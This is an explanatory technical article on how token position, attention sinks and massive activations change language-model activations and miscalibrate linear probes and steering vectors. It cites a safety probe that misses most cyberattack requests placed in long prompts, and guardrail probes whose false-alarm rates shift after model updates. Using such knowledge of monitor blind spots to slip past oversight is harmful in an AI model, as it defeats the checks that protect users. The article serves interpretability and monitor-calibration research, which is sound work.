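# How token position shifts language-model activations and miscalibrates probes and steering

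## Activations, probes and steering vectors: what depends on scale

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tuned a monitor on short prompts. It missed 13.69% of short requests for help with a cyberattack, and 99.13% when the same kind of request was inside a very long prompt.

A probe is a small classifier that turns a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, into a score and compares that score with a threshold. Steering adds a vector to the activations to change what the model writes. Developers usually choose the probe's threshold and the size of the added vector on short texts, but some models now accept a million tokens. Activations at token 200,000 may differ in size, average or spread from those at token 200. Whether such a difference does any harm depends on which parts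 of the computation are sensitive to scale.

### How a layer reads and writes

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's position t is its place in the text, counted from the start. The model represents each token as a vector of d numbers (several thousand in a large model) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step (often called the MLP), which works on each token separately. Each step adds its output to the token's vector, and this running sum is the *residual stream*. An *activation*, h_t, is the residual-stream vector of the token at position t at one layer, and its *norm*, r_t = ‖h_t‖, is its length.

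Most current models put a normalization in front of each step, an arrangement known as pre-norm. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out such a layer in two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

The normalization is usually RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It divides each component of the vector by the root mean square of all the components and multiplies the result by a learned gain g_i:

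n_i = g_i · h_i / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h_1² + h_2² + … + h_d²) / d)

RMS(h) is the norm of h divided by √d. If h doubles in length, so does RMS(h), and the factor cancels when h is divided by RMS(h). The older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the components, has the same property. The attention or feed-forward step therefore receives a rescaled copy of the activation that keeps its direction (up to the fixed gains) but not its norm. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) accordingly describes the forward computation as depending far more on direction than on scale.

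The layer's output, however, goes back into the unscaled stream, where the norm does matter. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that a layer produces nearly the same output for two activations with the same direction and different lengths, but that output turns the shorter one more. If the layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the activation, an activation of norm 10 turns by 45 degrees and one of norm 100 by less than 6. The layer cannot compensate, because normalization has already removed the norm from its input. It can fit its output only to the average norm over tokens, so the output is too large or too small for tokens with unusual norms.

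An activation's direction determines the next layer's input, while its norm determines how far a later addition can turn that direction. Adding a steering vector is in effect adding one more layer output, but one that does not depend on the token.

### What a probe and a steering vector compute

A linear probe consists of a weight vector w and a constant b. Its score for one token is

w·h_t + b = r_t ‖w‖ cos θ_t + b

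where θ_t is the angle between the activation and w. The norm, which the next layer never receives, multiplies the probe's evidence directly. Take a probe with ‖w‖ = 1, b = −2 and a threshold of 0, and an activation whose cosine with w is 0.3. At norm 10 the score is 1 and the probe flags the token. At norm 5 the score is −0.5 and the token passes, although the next layer's normalized input would be identical in the two cases.

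To score a whole text, the probe also needs an *aggregation*, a rule that turns many token scores into one. The monitor in the opening example took their mean. The threshold then comes from examples. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses a typical method, which is to score a set of harmless prompts and take the lowest threshold that at most 1% of them reach. This threshold marks where the top 1% of harmless scores began in that sample, and the probe does not adjust it when the scores shift.

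Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained separate probes on raw activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the norm alone. Across seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, probes on rescaled activations did about as well as those on raw ones, while probes on the norm alone did little better than chance. For these concepts, then, r_t scales the evidence but provides little or none itself. The datasets consist of questions, comments and reviews, so the result may not hold deep inside a very long text.

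Additive steering replaces h_t with

h_t + αv

When v is scaled to length 1, the *steering strength* α is the length of the vector added to the stream. Not everyone scales v this way. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), which describes an early version of the method, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient", typically below 15, and added the result to the stream. That coefficient is not comparable with α because it multiplies an unscaled difference.

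Steering doesn't change the model's behaviour if the strength α is too small, and it ruins the text if α is too large. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse the case where the vector is added at every position of the prompt. They prove that as α grows without limit, only the steering direction remains after the model's final normalization, and the next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt. How large α must be to approach that limit depends on the norm of the model's original activations.

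Both w and v usually come from contrasting examples. The steering vector v is commonly a difference of means, which is the average activation over examples that show the concept minus the average over examples that do not. Aparin and Gaintseva use 256 pairs of examples and take the activation at the last token of each prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use 500 generated responses per side, each 300 tokens long, and average over the tokens within each response before averaging across responses. Probes are usually fitted by logistic regression, which chooses w and b so that the scores separate the two groups.

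However v is computed, the examples come from a limited range of token positions. If both groups cover the same range, anything that position adds to every activation cancels in the subtraction and doesn't affect v. If the examples in one group are systematically longer, v includes some of the effect of position. A threshold involves no subtraction, so position can affect it even when both groups cover the same range.

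### Three ways the activations can shift

A simple model shows where position can enter. At a fixed layer, let

h_t = m_t + s_t (y u_t + e)

Here m_t is the average activation at position t and s_t is the scale of the variation around that average. The vector u_t separates tokens that carry the concept (y = 1) from those that do not (y = −1), with equally many of each, and e is everything else about the token, averaging zero. The probe's score becomes

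w·m_t + b + s_t (y w·u_t + w·e)

and position can act through m_t, through s_t or through u_t.

| What changes with position | Effect on a fixed probe | Effect on a fixed steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| The average, m_t | All scores move together, so the threshold cuts in the wrong place | The same push starts from a different point and ends at a different one |
| The scale, s_t, and with it usually r_t | Scores spread out or bunch together around their average | The same push is a smaller or larger share of the activation |
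| The concept's direction, u_t | w separates the two groups less well, at any threshold | v no longer points towards the concept |

A shift in a probe's average score is easy to miss because AUROC, the most common summary of a probe's quality, does not change when every score shifts equally. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, and it uses no threshold. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, built artificial data in which every score moves by the same amount. AUROC did not change, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, not far above a coin toss. But if a comparison mixes early and late tokens, an average that depends on position shifts their scores by different amounts, which changes the ranking too.

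The spread of the activations, s_t, and their norm, r_t, can change separately. If a large common average dominates the activations, their spread can double while their norms hardly change. If position multiplies the whole activation, including the average, both change by the same factor. A probe's error rate depends on the centre and spread of its scores, while a steering vector's effect depends on the activation norm.

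Shire and Kim show that a shift in the mean and spread of a probe's scores can sharply change its false-alarm rate, although in their case the shift came from a change of model. They froze probes and thresholds, replaced the underlying model with an updated release, and scored the same prompts again. In the worst of 18 comparisons, from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Rescaling the old harmless scores to the new mean and standard deviation reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases registered in advance, and in 17 of the 22 where the rate had really changed. Shifting the mean alone was not enough. These results don't show that position moves scores by such amounts, but they do suggest that the mean and spread of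 the scores are the right things to measure at different positions.

The rotation of u_t away from w is the worst of these faults because moving the threshold does not correct it. The gap between the two groups along w shrinks with the cosine of the angle between u_t and w while the noise stays the same, and beyond 90 degrees the probe's predictions reverse. Varshney's artificial data include a similarly weakened signal. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large uniform shift, but only 17–37% of the accuracy lost to the weakened signal.

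Real models do show reversals. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used logistic regression to find a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separates true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed conversations through the model and tested the direction after each turn. In a conversation about the model's own consciousness, false answers to questions on that topic came to score as more factual than true ones. Steering along a fixed direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

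Position alone cannot explain this. Answers to general science questions, tested at the same points in the same conversation, kept roughly their original places, and a science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. The content of the conversation changed the direction. Late tokens in real texts follow more content than early ones, so a study comparing the two must hold content fixed or randomize it before attributing any effect to position.

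### Position, length and depth

The *length* of a text is its total number of tokens, which is easy to confuse with a token's position. In a model that generates text from left to right, an activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Token 500 therefore has the same activation in a text of 600 tokens as in one of 600,000, provided that the first 500 tokens are identical and the model encodes position the same way in both. Extra length matters for a single token's score, or for a steering vector, only because it adds later positions.

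Length can also affect the score of a whole text through aggregation. Averaging 600,000 token scores can hide fifty high ones even if no activation has shifted. The 99.13% failure rate in the opening example combines any effect of position with this dilution, so it does not measure the effect of position alone.

*Depth* is the number of layers an activation has passed through, and norms also vary with it. In 2023 the post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reported that the norm in GPT-2 XL grew by about 4.5% a layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Most of the other models in the comparison also showed long stretches of exponential growth, though in some the norm fell for part of the way. Csordás and colleagues later found rapid growth in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Around the middle of that model, the layers' outputs drop sharply relative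 to the residual stream they are added to, and they recover only in the last few layers.

Some growth follows from addition alone. If n outputs of equal length are at right angles to one another, their sum is √n times as long as any one of them, and outputs that partly agree in direction add up faster. The steeper growth in GPT-2 XL requires the outputs themselves to lengthen with depth, and the 2023 measurements showed that they do. The explanation favoured in that work, though not claimed as proven, is that a layer which receives only normalized input cannot easily erase old information but can outweigh it by writing new information at a slightly larger scale. Growth with depth also depends on the model's design. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rescales the stream by the square root of the number of outputs added so far, to keep its size level.

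Activation norms grow with depth, so a fixed steering strength α would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives this as a reason to express strength as a fraction of the activation's norm. However, growth with depth doesn't show whether norms also grow with position. Isolating the effect of position requires comparing tokens at the same layer of the same model.

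## Attention sinks and the very large activations at the first token

Within a given layer, the first token usually has the largest norm. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), Kim, Shin and Park looked for the activation with the largest norm in each of sixteen 512-token texts, at every layer of a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. That norm averaged 11,854, and the largest single component averaged 11,840, so one dimension accounted for nearly all of the norm. The highest value, 17,536, came from the first token at layer 8.

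Later tokens also direct much of their attention to the first token, making it an attention sink. Attention sinks and very large activations usually occur together, but a model can have either without the other.

### Attention weights and the size of values

An attention step consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. From the normalized activations, each head computes a query q_t for the current token, and a key k_j and a value vector v_j for every token up to and including it. The weight that token t places on token j is

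A_tj = exp(q_t·k_j / √d_h) / Σ_{m ≤ t} exp(q_t·k_m / √d_h)

where d_h is the number of components in a query. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors, Σ_j A_tj v_j. This formula, the softmax, makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must place all of its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant.

An *attention sink* is a token that receives much of the attention whatever its meaning. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one standard model, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in layer 21. Many models' inputs begin with a special start-of-text token, which often becomes the sink. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) classifies 52–81% of all attention heads in three models of about a billion parameters as using that token as a sink.

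A *massive activation* is an extremely large value in a few fixed dimensions of a few tokens' residual-stream activations, so one can find it without looking at attention weights. A token can draw extra attention without having one. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that tokens marking boundaries in a text receive 1.4–1.7 times as much attention as content tokens. But in the dimensions where massive activations occur, the boundary tokens' median activation size is 0.71, compared with 0.73 for content tokens.

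### From a feed-forward layer to a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the first token through several Llama and Qwen models. In a model that reads from left to right, this token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. The attention step then reduces to multiplication by a matrix that is the same for every text, which turns the token's activation towards a particular direction, s.

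An early feed-forward step reacts strongly to that direction. In Llama 2 7B it is the one in the second layer, and in Qwen3 8B the one in the seventh. Feed-forward steps in these models multiply two linear functions of their input together, so the output can grow with the square of the input. In the few affected dimensions k, Sun and colleagues approximate it as

output_k ≈ λ_k (s·n)²

where n is the normalized activation and λ_k is a very large number. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same s, which is why they jump together and keep almost fixed proportions to one another.

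Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the large values persist through the middle layers, which typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller in these dimensions. Near the end, one or a few layers add values of about the same size and opposite sign, and the massive activation disappears. In Llama 2 7B this happens in layer 31 of 32. A probe on the last layer may therefore receive no massive activation, even when one dominates the middle layers of the same model.

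In between, every attention and feed-forward step receives a normalized copy of the activation. An activation with 4,096 components of size about 1 has a norm of about 64 and a root mean square of about 1, so normalization leaves it essentially unchanged. If one component is 1,000 instead, the norm rises to about 1,002 and the root mean square to 15.7. Normalization then reduces the large component to about 64 and each of the others to about 0.06, so whatever distinguished this token from others shrinks sixteenfold. Sun and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations were quite different from one another before the early feed-forward step but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

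The first token's input is nearly constant, so its key is too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, which makes the first token a sink. In the other heads, attention depends on content. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows that the amount of attention the first token receives can still vary between prompts in the middle and late layers.

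Attending to the first token adds little to the output, because its value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) draws the consequence. If v_0 ≈ 0 for the first token, then

Σ_j A_tj v_j ≈ (1 − A_t0) × (the average of the other value vectors, with weights rescaled to add up to 1)

A head that puts 80% of its attention on the first token therefore produces an output vector one fifth as long as it would without the sink. The sink can scale the head's output by a different amount at each token.

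Researchers still disagree about the trigger. The quadratic formula assumes that SiLU, a nonlinear function in the feed-forward step, passes its input through almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found this approximately true in only one of six models. They trace the massive activation to a single component of the feed-forward input, whose index is fixed for each model. In Llama-3.2-1B it is component 894, which was 8.8 for the first token in one example and about 1 or less for the other tokens. When they fed random vectors to the same feed-forward step, moving a vector's largest value into component 894 produced a massive activation, but moving it into component 0 or 1,742 did not. Their account also ends in a quadratic formula, so the dispute is more about what triggers the growth than how it happens.

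### Whether the large values cause the sinks

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat sinks as a result of massive activations. In the models they examined, sinks appear one layer after the massive activation. When they masked the input dimensions that normalization amplifies most, which makes the first token's vector less rigid, the sinks became weaker.

Those interventions were on models that had already learned to use massive activations. Sun and colleagues instead trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio below is the share of heads that put a large part of their attention on the first token.

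| Training variant | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm model | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each step's output | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each component | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gate on attention output, computed from the current activation | 4.5% | 202 |
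| Gate on attention output, computed from position only | 41.1% | 1,755 |

All six models predict text about equally well. The second and third still have sinks, though their activations are far smaller, so massive activations are not necessary for sinks. The fourth has few sinks and activations ten times as large as the standard model's. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with prediction from short contexts, where a head benefits from ignoring distant tokens.

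Both findings can be true because a standard model uses massive activations to produce its attention sinks, so disturbing those activations after training also disturbs the sinks. A model that cannot form massive activations during training learns another way to single out the first token.

Neither finding explains why training should produce such extreme sizes when normalization removes the size before each step. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients, the signals that tell training how to change each number in the model. The gradient that reaches the value vector of token s through one head is

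Σ_{t ≥ s} A_ts g_t

where g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t. If all later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients add up there. Chen and colleagues measured gradients at the first token that were typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. On the way back through normalization, a gradient is divided by roughly the root mean square of the activation. A very long activation therefore damps the excess, and on this account training makes the first token's activation long for that reason.

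They tested this by damping the gradients in another way. V-scale multiplies each value vector v by ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C), which weakens the gradient wherever the value vector is short, as it is at a sink. This also changes what the model computes, so they trained a control in which the factor affects only the gradients. In both versions, the first token's norm fell sharply but substantial sinks remained. The control is strong evidence that gradients play a part, since nothing else differed. However, the control had only 0.3 billion parameters, and the largest V-scale model had one billion.

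For anyone calibrating a probe or steering vector, the size of the first token's activation is therefore a poor guide to how much attention the token receives, and vice versa.

### Which tokens are affected

Almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first. Sun and colleagues placed each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text in seven Llama and Qwen models. More than 98% of the tokens produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so later in the text. The effect does not require a special start-of-text token. Qwen3-4B has no such token, and Shi and colleagues found massive activations on whatever token came first. Mao and colleagues saw the same in Llama-3.2-1B using random tokens without the start-of-text token.

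Later tokens can also be affected, most commonly delimiters such as full stops and newlines. In early layers, some heads make these delimiters attend mostly to themselves, so the attention step processes them much like a first token. Kim and colleagues found an average of about seven sinks per 512-token text, excluding the first position, and 43% to 45% of these were delimiters.

The location of the massive activation varies between models. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found that Mistral-7B has it at the first full stop in a text, not at the first token. If the text begins with a start-of-text token, the massive activation moves to that token and the full stop's activation becomes ordinary. If the start-of-text token is inserted after the full stop, both tokens have massive activations. In Llama-2, the massive activation depends on the first position in the text, not on the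 start-of-text token itself.

Leaving out the start-of-text token, an easy mistake when collecting activations, can change which positions have massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a model's middle layer lies along a single direction, where a high share is a sign of massive activations. In Llama-3.1-8B with its start-of-text token, that share drops to 3% once the first position is excluded. Without the token, it stays at 91% after the same exclusion, so some later tokens must have massive activations. In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, leaving out the token lowers the share from 77% to 9% with no position excluded.

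#### Repeated tokens

Any rule based on position fails on a long run of identical tokens. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied why models break down when told to repeat a word many times in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. They found that the activation norms of the repeated tokens grow with the number of repetitions until they resemble the first token's.

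This happens because the first attention layer outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector, however many there are. Suppose some other tokens precede repeated copies of the word "poem". As the number of copies grows, the share of attention on the other tokens shrinks towards zero, and the last copy's representation approaches that of a lone "poem" at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove this convergence and observed it at Llama-2's first attention layer within 500 repetitions.

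The same few neurons that write the first token's massive activation also respond to the copies. Setting those neurons to zero reduced the activation norms at both the first token and the copies. Sequences constructed from similar but not identical tokens had the same effect as exact repetition.

First tokens, delimiters and repeated tokens thus all receive little from early attention besides their own content. Position matters because it guarantees this for the first token, but the same can happen to other tokens anywhere in a text.

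#### Further sinks in long texts

Some models also form new sinks far from the start. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write long solutions to competition mathematics problems. In DeepSeek-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained on reasoning traces, they found sinks at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530. The activations of these tokens look ordinary up to layer 22, where a feed-forward step turns them towards the direction of the first token's activation and their norms rise several orders of magnitude above those of normal tokens.

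These *secondary sinks* draw less attention than the first token and last between 2 and 22 layers. They last longer if the feed-forward step writes a larger vector, and they tend to occur on tokens with little meaning of their own. Wong and colleagues fed the same solutions to 11 model families and found secondary sinks throughout the Qwen family but not in Llama-3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. The sinks were absent or weak in small base models and became more prominent after training on large amounts of mathematics.

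A long text has more places where a secondary sink can form, so a sample of late tokens from a Qwen model may contain extreme activations that a short calibration text lacks. Their presence also depends on the layer. Wong and colleagues detect the sinks by comparing each activation with the first token's at the same layer and flagging those with a cosine similarity above 0.95. This test works at any position, unlike skipping the first token.

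### How a few tokens dominate pooled statistics

Developers often estimate the mean and variance of activations by pooling all tokens of many texts. Suppose that one token in 128 has an extra value of 1,000 in one dimension, and that ordinary tokens deviate from their average by a vector of typical length 64, a total variance of 4,096. The rare token adds a variance of

(1/128) × (127/128) × 1,000² ≈ 7,750

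which is 65% of the new total. With an extra value of 10,000 the share is 99.5%. The pooled average then also moves by 78 in that dimension, more than the typical deviation of an ordinary token, although no ordinary token has changed.

Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance in activations lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. They used middle-layer activations from ten models, run on Wikipedia text cut into pieces of at most 128 tokens. PC1 accounted for 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They then recomputed PC1 without the first position.

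| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first position excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start-of-text token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Skipping the first token solves the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual input, and does almost nothing in Pythia and Qwen.

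Filtering by norm doesn't require knowing the positions. Delisle and Tan tested it on another model, Qwen3-8B, by discarding every activation whose norm exceeded 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At layer 7, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8% of tokens, about one per 128-token text, and PC1's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and the share stayed at 75%, but the cutoff of 10 reduced it to 8%. The cutoff therefore has to suit the layer. The texts were too short to contain the kind of secondary sinks found thousands of tokens into a text.

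Longer texts dilute the first token's effect on the variance, because they contain more ordinary tokens for each first token. In the example above, an extra value of 1,000 in one token out of 2,048 accounts for only 11% of the variance. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of 88% on pieces of 128 tokens, 67% at 512 tokens and 33% at about 2,000. Someone who compares pooled variances between short and long texts could mistake this dilution for a change in ordinary activations.

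A dominant direction also distorts measures of quality. Delisle and Tan studied *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. If PC1 holds a share w_1 of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained fraction outside PC1 ≈ total unexplained fraction / (1 − w_1)

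For Qwen-2.5-7B, w_1 is so close to 1 that the division multiplies the error by about 890. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside PC1, where most of the differences between ordinary tokens lie.

Massive activations can also make linear probes less accurate. Kim and colleagues trained probes to predict the next token from the activations of a standard Qwen model. In layers 8 to 28, where massive activations are present, the probes did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Standardizing each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removed most of the deficit. The rest, in layers 8 to 17, disappeared when they also excluded the first position. The activations had contained the information before these changes, but a few dimensions on a far larger scale made the probes hard to fit in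 the training time allowed.

The large values can't be removed from the running model, because it depends on them. Oh and colleagues zeroed five rows in each of two Llama-3-8B weight matrices, choosing the rows that contribute most to the massive activation. These rows hold about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, but zeroing them raised its average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8 to 123. Delisle and Tan edited the stream directly, replacing each token's component along PC1 with the overall average. Prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

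They then replaced the component with its average *at the same position*. Llama's loss returned to 2.60, while Qwen's fell only to 4.44. Position alone determines nearly everything Llama uses in this direction, but what Qwen uses also depends on which tokens the text contains, which averages by position don't capture.

### Models trained with weaker sinks

If a sink serves to turn down a head's output, a model with an explicit control should not need one. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that multiplies the output Y of each attention head by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's normalized activation X:

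Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here W is a learned matrix, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies component by component. The design was tested in models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. With the gates, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models predicted text slightly better. Alibaba has since used such gates in Qwen3-Next.

The gate also shrinks the activations. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the mean largest activation in Qiu and colleagues' experiments fell from about 1,053 to about 94. Kim and colleagues compared matched models with and without the gate and found that the largest token norm fell from 11,854 to 146 in the Qwen model from the opening example, and from 379 to 108 in Pythia-410M. Pooled statistics from gated models should therefore be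 much less sensitive to the first token, although a norm of 146 may still be well above that of a typical token.

The gate has to respond to the context, separately in each head. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, gates that depended only on position or on the token's identity left most of the sinks in place, along with activations near 2,000. A single gate for all heads reduced the largest activation to 316 but left a sink ratio of 31%. In Qiu and colleagues' models, sharing gate scores across heads also shrank the activations, but the first token kept 30.1% of the attention.

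The gated model also performed better on texts longer than its training length. It scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of long-context tasks, compared with 31.7 for the version without a gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* notes that the evidence extends only to that length, while some deployed models accept a million tokens.

Other designs change the softmax. Some replace it with a function that can return zero for every token, and others add a learned sink term, an extra entry in the denominator that belongs to no token and absorbs unneeded attention. Either change lets a head withhold attention without a sink token, but weaker sinks do not guarantee smaller activations. When Sun and colleagues trained only on late positions, the sink ratio fell by more than two thirds but the largest activation grew tenfold. Researchers using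 a model with one of these designs therefore still need to measure its activation norms before treating its first token like any other.

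## How activation size and spread change over ordinary tokens

In most models that researchers have measured, the activation norms of ordinary tokens barely change with position, at least in short texts. Less is known about the spread of the activations. Later tokens can attend to more tokens than earlier ones, and an average over more tokens varies less.

### Norms at different positions

Aparin and Gaintseva recorded activation norms in seven models on ten text collections, including news, scientific papers, stories, code and questions. They worked at a layer three quarters of the way through each model (layer 24 in the 8-billion-parameter Llamas) and calculated the *coefficient of variation* (CV), which is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. These are the averages over the ten collections:

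| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

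The middle column is so much larger than the others because it pools sinks with ordinary tokens. Suppose a share p of the tokens have norm k and all the others have norm 1. Then

CV = (k − 1) √(p(1 − p)) / (1 + p(k − 1))

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B the first token's norm is about 14 times the typical norm at later positions. At that ratio, the norms in a 100-token prompt have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 114%, even if all the later norms are identical. With the same first and later norms, the CV falls to 41% in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 13% in one of 10,000.

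Whatever p is, this CV can't exceed (k − 1)/(2√k). For the CV to reach 478.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, some prompt tokens must therefore have norms at least 94 times as large as others. The norm at a given position can still be predictable. In the Llama and Mistral measurements, the start-of-text token had exactly the same norm in all eight prompts.

Aparin and Gaintseva also calculated the CV at each position. In the Llama and Qwen models, it was unusual at the first few prompt tokens and then levelled off. For generated tokens, the average norm was nearly constant across positions in most of the instruction-tuned models. This is better evidence of stability than the pooled CV of 12.5% in the table, because drift and random scatter can produce the same pooled figure. For example, a norm that rose steadily with position, without scatter, would also have a CV of 12.5% if the total rise from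 the first generated token to the last were 43% of its average.

How far the plateau extends is unclear, because Aparin and Gaintseva do not state in their text how many positions they measured. The lengths they give for their other experiments are short, at 128 generated tokens in the steering tests and at most 512 tokens per passage for measuring perplexity. Their results therefore don't justify assuming that norms are still flat at position 10,000.

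Two models depart from the pattern. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the variation in the last prompt token's norm ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on arXiv papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect the architecture, because Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each attention and feed-forward step before adding the output to the residual stream. The other exception is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose norms vary by 89.6% when it generates text freely. One possible cause, which Aparin and Gaintseva did not test, is that base models often get stuck repeating text, and long runs of repeated tokens can acquire norms like the first token's.

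Content also affects the norm. Zhang, Ding and colleagues argue in *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) that if an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, its squared norm is close to the sum of the features' squared strengths. They found that norms rise at critical steps of a model's reasoning. Norms could therefore rise over a long solution whose critical steps come late, even if position had no effect.

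### How attention averages away variation

Take one attention head and one component of its value vectors. Suppose the head spreads its attention uniformly over N tokens, whose values v_1, …, v_N are independent and each have variance σ². The output is

o = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_N) / N

The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, here Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². Therefore

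Var(o) = Nσ² / N² = σ²/N

and the standard deviation is σ/√N, or σN^(−0.5). In a model that reads from left to right, a token at position t can attend to t tokens, so N grows with position. Between positions 100 and 10,000 the output's standard deviation would fall tenfold.

If the weights are fixed but unequal, the variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The variance shrinks fastest with text length when attention is uniform. If a head always puts half of its attention on one token, the variance stays at or above σ²/4, so the standard deviation is at least half of its original value however long the text is.

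Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, extend the result to weights that depend on the tokens. They assume that a fixed query attends to tokens drawn independently from a finite vocabulary, and that the values average zero. With s_j for the score that the query gives to token j, the output is

Σ_j exp(s_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The published proof has a gap because it keeps only the pairs of tokens whose values have the same sign, then treats the expected product of such a pair as zero. The conclusion still holds, by a simpler argument. Dividing the numerator and denominator by N makes each an average over N independent draws. Each average approaches a fixed number as N grows, so their ratio does too. This argument also works when the values don't average zero, in which case the output approaches a nonzero constant that is the same for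 every text.

Li and colleagues then measured the effect in Llama-3.2-1B. They ran 100 sequences of each length N through the model and calculated the standard deviation of one fixed component of the first layer's attention output. For random tokens with the positional encoding switched off, which satisfies the independence assumption, the standard deviation fell roughly as N^(−0.5). With the positional encoding on, it no longer followed that law but still clearly declined, both for random tokens and for consecutive sentences of real text. The measurement covers only one component in one layer, and the first layer is a special case because the tokens have not yet exchanged information there.

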